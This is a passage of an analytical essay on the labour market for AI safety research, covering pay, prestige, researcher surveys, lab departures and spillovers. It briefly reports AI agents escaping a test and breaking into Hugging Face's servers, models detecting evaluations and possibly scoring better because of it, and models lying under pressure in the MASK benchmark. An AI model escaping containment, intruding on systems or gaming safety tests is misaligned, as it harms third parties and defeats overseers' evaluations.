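How much Anthropic employees will donate is uncertain. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that the shares could crash, that employees could spend the money on luxuries such as yachts, and that billionaires have rarely turned to charity until long after their companies went public. Not all the donations will go to AI safety. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* reports that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where a donation does the most good. The movement funds AI safety, but it also supports global health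 and neglected causes such as the welfare of shrimp and wild animals.

Donors who still own lab shares have a conflict of interest. They may want safety research but hesitate to fund a group that campaigns for their old employer to slow down, because its success would reduce both their wealth and their future gifts. They may be more willing to fund interpretability and evaluations than anything that threatens the labs' growth.

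Donations also complicate the choice of career. A capabilities researcher who gives a safety nonprofit $1 million a year provides enough to pay roughly one safety researcher. Whether the world is better off depends on how much harm her own work does and whether the nonprofit can find someone good to hire. The lab could also have hired someone else in her place, perhaps someone who would have donated nothing.

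### How many people would higher safety pay move?

Donors could use the money to raise salaries at safety nonprofits. What this achieves depends on elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. A simple model shows how much depends on it. Let s be the share of researchers who choose safety and r the pay in safety divided by the pay in capabilities. Then

s/(1 − s) = k × r^η

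The left side is the odds of choosing safety, meaning the number of people in safety for each person in capabilities. The elasticity is η, and k stands for everything else that affects the choice, such as interest in the work and the number of vacancies.

Suppose 5 percent of researchers choose safety when it pays a third as much as capabilities. The odds of choosing safety are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Safety pay then rises to half of capabilities pay, so the pay ratio r becomes 1.5 times as large. With an elasticity of 1, the odds rise by half, to 0.079, and the share choosing safety becomes 7.3 percent. With an elasticity of 3, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and the share becomes 15.1 percent.

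The elasticity also determines the cost of each additional safety researcher. In the table, 1,000 researchers choose between capabilities jobs that pay $900,000 and safety jobs whose pay rises from $300,000 to $450,000. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Elasticity | Share in safety after the rise | Researchers added | Extra payroll per researcher added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 11 | $1.2 million |
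| 1 | 7.3% | 23 | $770,000 |
| 3 | 15.1% | 101 | $520,000 |

Each additional researcher costs more than the new salary of $450,000 because the 50 people already in safety get the rise too. At low elasticities, most of the money goes to them. A funder who believed the elasticity was 0.5 might do better to spend the money on compute or training newcomers, while one who believed it was 3 would want to raise salaries quickly.

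No published study appears to estimate how strongly pay draws AI researchers to capabilities work. Comparing how many people join higher-paying and lower-paying employers wouldn't isolate the effect of pay, because the labs that pay most also have the most compute and some of the best-known researchers. Someone who joins OpenAI might have gone there for half the money. A nonprofit could learn more by advertising similar jobs at randomly chosen salaries and asking applicants what other offers they have.

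Even a good estimate would need careful use. The model assumes that anyone who wants a safety job can get one, but a nonprofit that raises salaries without creating posts attracts better applicants and employs no more people. If half of the 23 people in the middle row would otherwise have worked on a lab's alignment team, the pay rise adds only about 12 researchers to the field, and the cost of each doubles to over $1.5 million. And if Murphy and colleagues are right, the few researchers Meta was trying to hire would be the least likely to move to safety.

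## How much do prestige and conviction matter?

Many people accept lower pay to do work they find more interesting or worthwhile. For an AI researcher, that can mean giving up several hundred thousand dollars a year. Whether safety organizations can compete with the frontier labs for researchers depends on how many will give up that much.

### What scientists pay to do open science

Comparing the average pay of two kinds of job doesn't show how much pay people give up for freedom, because the ablest scientists tend to get more of both. The economist Scott Stern (2004) got around this by comparing several job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral post at a leading university or medical centre. According to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Williams (2015), 66 of them had received 164 offers in total. Stern asked whether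 each employer would let them publish, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether they could continue their own projects.

Stern found that, among job offers made to the same person, those from employers committed to open science paid about 20 percent less. The result was similar when university jobs were excluded, so low academic pay can't explain it. Jobs with better colleagues or more choice of project also tended to pay less. When Stern compared offers across different people, the open-science discount disappeared.

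His model shows why. It gives the wage as

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S

Here γ is the scientist's ability, β₀ is what each unit of ability is worth to the firm, and S is 1 if the firm practises open science and 0 otherwise. Openness raises the scientist's productivity by βₛ, and she gets a share φ of that gain through bargaining. She values openness at αₛ, so she will accept that much less pay to have it.

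Suppose a scientist with an ability of 1 can earn $100,000 at a closed firm or $80,000 at an open one, and a scientist with an ability of 1.25 can earn $125,000 or $100,000. Each would earn 20 percent less at the open firm. But if the abler scientist chooses the open firm and the other chooses the closed one, both earn $100,000, and comparing their salaries shows no discount. Even the 20 percent discount understates how much scientists value openness, because the open firm passes on some of its productivity gain to them in wages.

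The sample was small and covered only biologists. Williams also points out that Stern can't rule out a less idealistic motive, since scientists may want publications to help them get their next job. *The Price of Silence* suggests that career benefits are only part of the reason. Scientists who valued publishing mainly because it helped them in the job market asked for a smaller pay rise to give it up than those who wanted to advance knowledge.

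People also vary widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering to weigh publishing against pay. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary. But of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates from top universities, and those who thought themselves especially able, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also required higher pay than other candidates even at a firm that allowed it.

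A discount of 20 percent is small beside the pay gap in AI. A researcher who turns down $900,000 at a lab for $300,000 at a nonprofit gives up two thirds of her pay, and few of Stern's biologists probably faced such a choice. But safety organizations need to attract only researchers who care enough to accept such a cut. If one in a hundred of the world's roughly 100,000 machine-learning researchers did, that would be 1,000 people, about as many as now do technical safety research full-time.

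### Who prefers industry?

*Academia or Industry?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2024), a preliminary draft, cites recent evidence that many doctoral graduates prefer industrial research. This preference may help explain the growing number of scientists in industry, which is commonly put down to universities having too few permanent posts and keeping the ablest people. An earlier survey of some 400 doctoral students, reported in *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), found that those who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources. They were also more interested in work close to a finished product, and had a weaker "taste for science", the wish to publish and choose one's own questions.

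Frontier labs appeal to people on both sides of that divide. Besides pay and computing power, they offer early access to the systems the whole field wants to understand. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier 2026, written with Bharat Chandar) reports that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has. For each day of human labour, the median researcher there gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents. A scientist who cares only about discovery could reasonably decide that she will discover more at OpenAI, even if she can publish less of what she finds.

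Universities and nonprofits can still let researchers choose their topics. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), whose model Williams also describes, argue that this makes early research cheaper there, because researchers accept lower pay for more freedom. A drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed, each with an even chance, is worth about $10 million before the first stage and $5 billion before the last. Saving on salaries therefore matters at the start, but by the end it matters much more that everyone works on the drug. Alignment research may be nearer the start, since nobody yet knows which approach will work. That would favour universities and nonprofits, provided they can get the compute and models they need.

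### Does safety work earn respect?

No survey directly measures prestige among AI researchers, but labs bidding for researchers in 2025 favoured people known for building successful models. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that labs let their researchers boast of their successes and criticize rivals on X, so someone whose method ends up in a famous model can become well known without publishing it. Well-known researchers attract others who want to work with them. The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for better colleagues, but researchers who join a frontier lab get better colleagues and higher pay.

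Safety has gained eminent supporters. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), alongside Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner. Bengio, Russell and Yao sat on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

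But most of these people became famous for other work. Hinton and Bengio won their prize for the methods that made today's models possible. Their support makes it easier for a student to tell her supervisor that she wants to work on safety, but it doesn't show that safety research will earn her a reputation.

The support of famous scientists doesn't persuade everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two earlier polls that used the wording of the 2023 statement. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

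Better evidence comes from researchers who weren't selected for their views. Safety's share of conference papers has risen since 2019, which shows that reviewers now regularly accept such work. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future, has also asked them whether society should give safety research a higher priority. About half said yes in 2016, 69 percent in the summer of 2022, and about the same share in 2023, so most of the change came before ChatGPT appeared.

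### What AI researchers say about safety

The 2023 survey is the main source on researchers' opinions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. The survey defined safety research as work, including policy research, aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. About 70 percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize such research more than it does now, according to DailyAI, a news site.

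Other surveys asked about the danger itself. The table includes three that Grace and colleagues summarize.

| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 524 authors at two machine-learning conferences | 20% | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI: 2% |
| 2022 | 327 authors at computational linguistics conferences | 5% | 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war |
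| 2023 | 216 computer science professors | Not given | 72% optimistic about where AI will end up, 17% pessimistic |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | 15% | Median chance of human extinction or something similar: 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |

Critics of the 2023 survey suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. The median respondent among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also put the risk of extinction or something similar at 5 percent. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the risk estimates, but weaker support for the 70 percent figure, which comes from a different question.

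The percentages may not mean much. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked the question. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but a reply of "5 percent" could still mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The survey is also three years old. AI Impacts repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. A newer survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had about 50 percent more respondents, though AI Impacts criticizes its 4 percent response rate and its less transparent selection of invitees. Respondents could describe their worries in their own words. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's account published by Responsible AI UK, concludes that most worries were about more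 immediate social problems. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team as finding "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology".

These surveys conflict less than they seem to, because someone who never thinks of extinction unprompted may still put its chance at 5 percent when asked in a survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts prioritized the risks of AI, but such a panel can't show what the typical machine-learning researcher thinks.

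### Why so few do what most support

In 2023, about 70 percent of AI researchers wanted more safety research, while 1.5 percent of papers at the main conferences were about safety. Researchers could hold this view without hypocrisy, because the survey asked what society should do rather than what they themselves should do. If they all thought the right share was 5 percent, they could all answer "more" even though only about one researcher in thirty would need to switch to safety. Safety's share of papers has since passed 5 percent, and nobody knows how many of those respondents would still want more.

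A shortage of jobs probably explains part of the gap. In the 2023 survey, 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If that held for all 100,000 machine-learning researchers, about 10,000 would be seriously interested in the subject, roughly ten times the number of full-time technical safety researchers. Interested people were probably more likely to reply, and some may have concluded that the danger is small. Even so, there seem to be far more people who might take a safety job than there are jobs. But the shortage can't explain why more academics haven't switched, because a professor who chooses her own topics doesn't need a vacancy.

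Doubts about the problem explain more of it. In the 2022 survey of computational linguists, 64 percent rejected the idea that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. Many people who want more safety research may have other risks in mind, such as AI-generated misinformation, which about 80 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey considered an important concern. A researcher who works on detecting false claims may feel that she is already doing her part, even if METR wouldn't call her work safety research.

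Others accept the problem but doubt that they can do much about it now. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, just over half of respondents called the alignment problem, as described to them, very important or one of the most important problems in AI. A similar share thought it harder than other problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. That is a coherent reason to support safety research and still do something else, though the reason may be weaker now that there are better models to experiment on.

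Habit is harder to measure, because few people would name it as a reason, but mathematics offers an indirect test. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Soviet mathematicians moved to America, where they competed mostly in fields where Soviet mathematics was strong. Borjas and Doran (2012), in another study Williams describes, classified American mathematicians by what they had published before 1990. Those whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics later published 0.13 fewer papers a year, or about 2.2 fewer by 2008, which was a third of an average mathematician's output. If changing fields were easy, more of them could have avoided the competition. An expert in efficient training may likewise hesitate to start again as a beginner in interpretability.

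But AI capabilities and safety research have much more in common than most branches of mathematics do, and the safety share of conference papers more than quintupled between 2023 and 2026. Habit evidently doesn't stop researchers from trying a safety project. It may do more to keep them from giving up a successful line of capabilities research. Overall, the evidence suggests that the number of job openings limits how many people work on safety full-time, while doubts about the problem and its tractability matter more for people who can already choose their topic.

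### Who stays and who moves

If conviction strongly affects careers, labs with a reputation for safety should keep their staff longer. In May 2025, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, published one of the few comparisons of retention across labs. Two years after joining, 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits remained, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11 percent of its recruits each year and OpenAI lost 18 percent. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way.

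These figures fit the idea that Anthropic's mission attracts people, since it was the lab most closely associated with safety, but they also fit other explanations. Anthropic was hiring quickly, and its staff expected their shares to rise. If SignalFire's ratios compare numbers of moves, they also partly reflect OpenAI's and DeepMind's larger staffs. DeepMind, which didn't have the same reputation for safety, kept almost as large a share of its recruits as Anthropic did. The figures predate most of Meta's bidding and Anthropic's stock market listing, and they don't separate safety researchers from other employees.

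Staff can also act on their convictions without leaving. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition for "pacing the frontier", according to Curi. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in 2026, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. So even if few employees leave, that doesn't mean the rest are content with their company's approach to safety.

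### A safety reputation as a recruiting advantage

An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped move the company towards supporting state laws on AI. OpenAI says its positions come from what it sees in its own technology, and public hostility to AI was also growing, so the researchers may not have been decisive. But executives would have had more reason to listen to them if they thought some might leave over safety.

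A good reputation may save a lab money too. If researchers accepted 20 percent less to work at a lab they considered responsible, as the biologists in Stern's study did to do open science, a lab that would otherwise pay 500 researchers $1 million each would save $100 million a year. Anthropic's staff costs in Britain are lower than OpenAI's, which could reflect such a discount, but the two labs may also employ different mixes of staff there, and their share awards were growing at different rates.

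The lab doesn't have to spend the savings on safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's filing for its stock market listing as presenting a safety mission alongside a plan to have AI improve AI. On that reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A researcher who joins because she trusts Anthropic more than its competitors may well spend her time making its models more capable.

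When a researcher who worries about AI takes a capabilities job at a company she considers careful, the effect on the split between capabilities and safety work depends on where she would otherwise have gone. If she would have done the same work at Meta, the number of capabilities researchers stays the same, and the company she considers more careful gains an advantage. If she would have joined METR or studied alignment at a university, safety research loses someone who cared about it. Her conviction makes the second case more likely than it would be for a recruit who cares only about money, because people who worry about AI are the most likely to have considered a safety job.

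## What happens to safety researchers inside frontier labs?

If our doctoral student accepts the offer from the lab's alignment team, the lab will employ one more safety researcher. But the lab decides what she works on, how it judges her and what she may tell outsiders, so it can change how much safety research it does without hiring or firing anyone.

### How a lab steers the work

A safety researcher in a separate alignment group with its own leader might spend a year studying whether models conceal their aims. On a product's safety team, she would more likely work on faults that customers notice. The two jobs need similar skills, so managers can easily borrow people from one for the other. Fortune (2024) credits researchers who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with methods that keep chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. Researchers'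 work also depends on what the leadership cares about. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which leaves managers a lot of room to decide what counts as safety work.

Launch deadlines also take up research time. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, covered 12 launches in his three and a half years there, or about one every 15 weeks. If our student left her own project for five weeks of testing at each launch, she would lose a third of her year. The testing is safety work, but its purpose is to find problems in a nearly finished model. A headcount would still include her as a full-time alignment researcher.

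Promotion probably pushes in the same direction, although the labs don't publish their criteria. A manager can easily see that someone fixed an embarrassing fault before a launch, but a year spent looking for hidden goals in a model and finding none is much harder to judge. If managers review their staff every six months, researchers may drift towards quick, visible results without anyone telling them to.

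Publication rules matter more for safety research than for most other work at a lab, because much of its benefit to society comes from other developers copying it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune in 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, and Kokotajlo was already a critic of the company. Even without forbidding a paper, a lab may discourage the next one by holding it in review for a few months, especially if the researcher is young and needs publications to get her next job.

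### The departures of 2026

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had broken up the seven-person team and moved its members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He described the new role as serving the same goal, that AGI should benefit all of humanity (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*).

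OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission, not to do alignment research, so closing it was a smaller loss for that research than the name suggests. The closure is better evidence of how easily a lab can dissolve a team than of how much technical safety research OpenAI does. OpenAI's earlier breakup of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, was a greater loss for technical safety research.

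Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in the same month. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* attributes his resignation to conflicts of values.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention, but Coxon was a capabilities researcher. He had spent three years on pretraining, nearly all of them at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they must get to very powerful AI first because no rival would be as careful.

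Coxon's complaint was mostly about where the race was heading. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make it skip steps in overseeing its models. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes a selfish motive less likely, but he had been there for only four months and had seen little of the company.

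Anthropic's leaders disputed only part of this. The company told CBS it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post critical of Anthropic. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

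Coxon thought the danger might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

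Part of the dispute concerns METR. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

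Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules said. Both accounts could be partly true if a researcher broke a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Whichever account is right, a colleague who isn't sure why Korbak was fired may tell METR less. The three also said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

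Robinson's resignation became public at about the same time. In an essay for the Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not careful enough and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little time for caution, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson blamed the culture more than any missing rule, and Simon (2026) reports the same complaint in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. If he is right, new safety practices would help less, because staff would still have to carry them out in the time between launches.

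### Do safety researchers leave more often?

These cases can't show whether safety researchers leave frontier labs unusually often. SignalFire's career data implied that OpenAI lost about 18 percent of its recruits each year. If that rate still holds and applies to safety staff, about 36 people would leave in an ordinary year using the broad count of roughly 200 OpenAI safety staff, or about three using the narrow count of 15. The three dismissals and Robinson's resignation make four departures, which is very few by the broad count and slightly more than usual by the narrow one.

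The public cases are also an unusual sample, because researchers who leave with a warning get into the newspapers and those who leave to have a child or join another lab usually don't. The size of the audience is a poor measure of how serious the problem is. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares two similar posts. Coxon's got more than 100 million views within days, while a 2024 post by Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon resigned.

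The 2024 report that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left is better evidence, because it compares the number who left with the size of the group. To do the same for 2026, a lab would have to list everyone on its safety and capabilities teams in January and record where each person was in December. Where people go matters as much as how many leave. A safety researcher who moves to METR is still doing safety research. Coxon's departure took someone out of capabilities work without adding anyone to technical safety, since he told TIME that he hoped to explain the future of AI to the public (*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*).

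The cases are more useful as evidence of why people stay. Coxon talked to many colleagues before leaving and found that most agreed the industry's course was risky. He said they had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, similarly said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A lab can therefore keep its safety researchers even when they think it is going too fast.

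### Does safety work speed up capabilities?

Safety researchers who stay can also advance capabilities without meaning to, which is called a spillover. Training on human feedback is again the main example. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Because the method needed so little human time, it was practical for companies building products.

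In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed how much the method could improve language models. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Feedback had made the smaller model much better at doing what people asked, though not more knowledgeable than GPT-3.

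How much this sped up AI depends on what would have happened otherwise. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in 2023 that the effect was small, because developers could have made models almost as useful by training them on examples of good answers. Critics reply that ChatGPT set off a wave of investment, so even a modest delay might have been valuable. Both could be right. A simpler method would probably have produced a popular chatbot eventually, but nobody knows whether that would have taken three months or three years.

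Safety research also gave OpenAI a reason to build bigger models. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei, then in charge of safety teams at OpenAI, wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss their values with, which helped motivate the work on GPT-2. He then pushed to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. He planned to get ahead and use the lead to make the model safe before releasing it. But other companies saw from GPT-3 what scale could achieve, and some began to follow.

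Amodei and several colleagues then left and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has long presented itself as the more responsible lab, and *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that it recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Amodei justifies building frontier models by arguing that a careful company can succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic did show some restraint early on. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) reports that the company trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public.

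That restraint didn't keep Anthropic behind the frontier for long. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of Amodei's essay, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is now winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A new competitor can also make the other labs less careful. In Gan's model, each of three equal labs ignores two thirds of the benefit of waiting, and adding a fourth equal lab would raise that share to three quarters.

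The founding of Anthropic shows that people can start from concern about safety and end up advancing the frontier. It is harder to tell whether it made AI arrive faster or more dangerously than it otherwise would have. The founders might have done much the same capabilities work had they stayed at OpenAI, and OpenAI might have become less careful without Anthropic to compete with. The answer depends partly on whether the race to the top works.

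### When safety scores rise with capability

Spillovers are hard to measure partly because many tests of safety also measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score for each model. That score captured about three quarters of the variation between models. The paper then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

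Scores on several safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical ranking, for a well-known test of truthfulness and for one of moral judgment. But scores on bias had little relation to capability, and more capable models did worse on safety when the test measured knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company or researcher presents an ordinary gain in capabilities as progress on safety.

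Because of this correlation, a rising score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of the safety team's contribution. Suppose a lab's new model scores 80 on truthfulness and its old one scored 70. If models as capable as the new one usually score 79, the lab's safety work can account for only one of the ten points. The correlation doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities, since it could arise entirely because more knowledgeable models give more truthful answers, whatever the safety team does.

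Safety research can spill over into capabilities even when the correlation is low. A team could find a new way to train models to resist attacks, and its colleagues could use the same method to train models to program better. To measure the spillover, a lab would have to apply the method to one of two otherwise identical models and test the safety and capabilities of both.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by many of the same researchers, later made the distinction clearer with a test that separates lying from being wrong. The researchers first ask a model what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

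Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because stronger models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan adds that when they don't, the consequences can be worse. For example, a weaker model could not have carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Measuring safety is also a problem. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely detect when they are being tested and reason about it. A stronger model could score better on a safety test because it is better at detecting tests, and neither the benchmark nor a correlation with capability would reveal that.

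### The case for joining a lab

The best reason for a safety researcher to work at a frontier lab is access to the strongest models. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could barely deceive anyone or act in the world. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a researcher who can use only last year's models may not see the behaviour she most needs to understand.

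This advantage could shrink. In the same essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, and he wants governments to require this of other labs. Evaluators could then study unreleased models without working for the lab, though they still wouldn't control training.

Lab researchers can also influence their company's decisions. Curi reports that OpenAI, partly under pressure from its staff, backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. A source close to the White House complained that researchers had "neutered" the company in policy debates, which suggests they do have influence. Insiders can also warn the public about things outsiders wouldn't know. Hubinger's statement carried weight because he still worked at Anthropic.

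But researchers' influence depends on how hard they are to replace. Curi attributes their leverage to the extreme shortage of the best machine-learning scientists, and most of the biggest pay packages have gone to people who build models. A new member of the alignment team has much less leverage. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers despite the controversy it could expect, so even established ones can't assume they are too valuable to dismiss.

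Safety researchers and their colleagues may influence each other through everyday contact, though nobody has measured this. A pretraining researcher who has lunch every day with someone worried about AI may take the danger more seriously than one who never meets such a person. The safety researcher could also get used to her colleagues' pace and come to think it normal.

### The appeal to leave

In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (8 October 2026), Bengio asks this of researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He grants that people inside the labs have far more information and resources. But he thinks the labs' safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He also rejects the argument that a responsible company must build the technology before a worse one does, because he believes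 no company or country is prepared to build it safely.

As part of his case, Bengio writes that he played down the risks of AI for years because he loved his research and couldn't face the possibility that it did harm. Lab employees have the same reason to believe that their work helps, and a large financial one as well. These motives give them good reason to check their arguments carefully, but don't show that the arguments are wrong.

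Bengio has his own interests here, since he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people, and he says it lacks "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, including compute, that would support 40 people for five years. Bengio hopes to raise billions more, but for now LawZero could employ only a fraction of the people who might take his advice, and the rest would need jobs elsewhere.

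Bengio's claim that the labs have given safety research lower priority is also hard to confirm. Safety's share of published work fell at Anthropic but rose at OpenAI by the end of 2025, and neither company reports how many researchers work on each team. Robinson's complaint about launches supports Bengio's claim, but it is more about how much care OpenAI takes than how many researchers it employs.

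The most serious objection to urging people who prioritize safety to leave is that the appeal would mostly reach those already worried, and the lab would keep the colleagues who worry least. Bengio could answer that worried researchers have been inside the labs for years and the race has only got faster, but that doesn't show what the labs would have done without them.

### Who would otherwise hold the job?

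Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks that a unique senior post in government or at a nonprofit can matter more than one more senior post at a lab, even if labs aren't harmful. Irving has experience of both labs and government, having worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, but he also has an interest in recruiting researchers to his institute.

His view makes most sense as a claim about runners-up. A lab that pays several times as much as a government institute can usually find another excellent safety researcher, while the institute may find only one person with the right experience who will accept the salary. The invented figures below show how this could change the best choice for a senior researcher with offers from both. They measure useful safety research per year, with her output first and the runner-up's second.

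| | Strong runner-up at the lab only | Weak runners-up at both | Strong runners-up at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab post | 10 or 9 | 10 or 5 | 10 or 9 |
| Institute post | 6 or 2 | 6 or 2 | 6 or 5.5 |
| Total if she joins the lab | 12 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Total if she joins the institute | 15 | 11 | 15 |

Her work is always worth more at the lab. But when the lab has a strong runner-up and the institute doesn't, she adds more by joining the institute. She should choose the lab if its runner-up is much weaker than she is, which might happen when the lab needs someone to lead a whole programme. When both employers have strong runners-up, her choice makes little difference, and this may be usual for a new graduate like our student.

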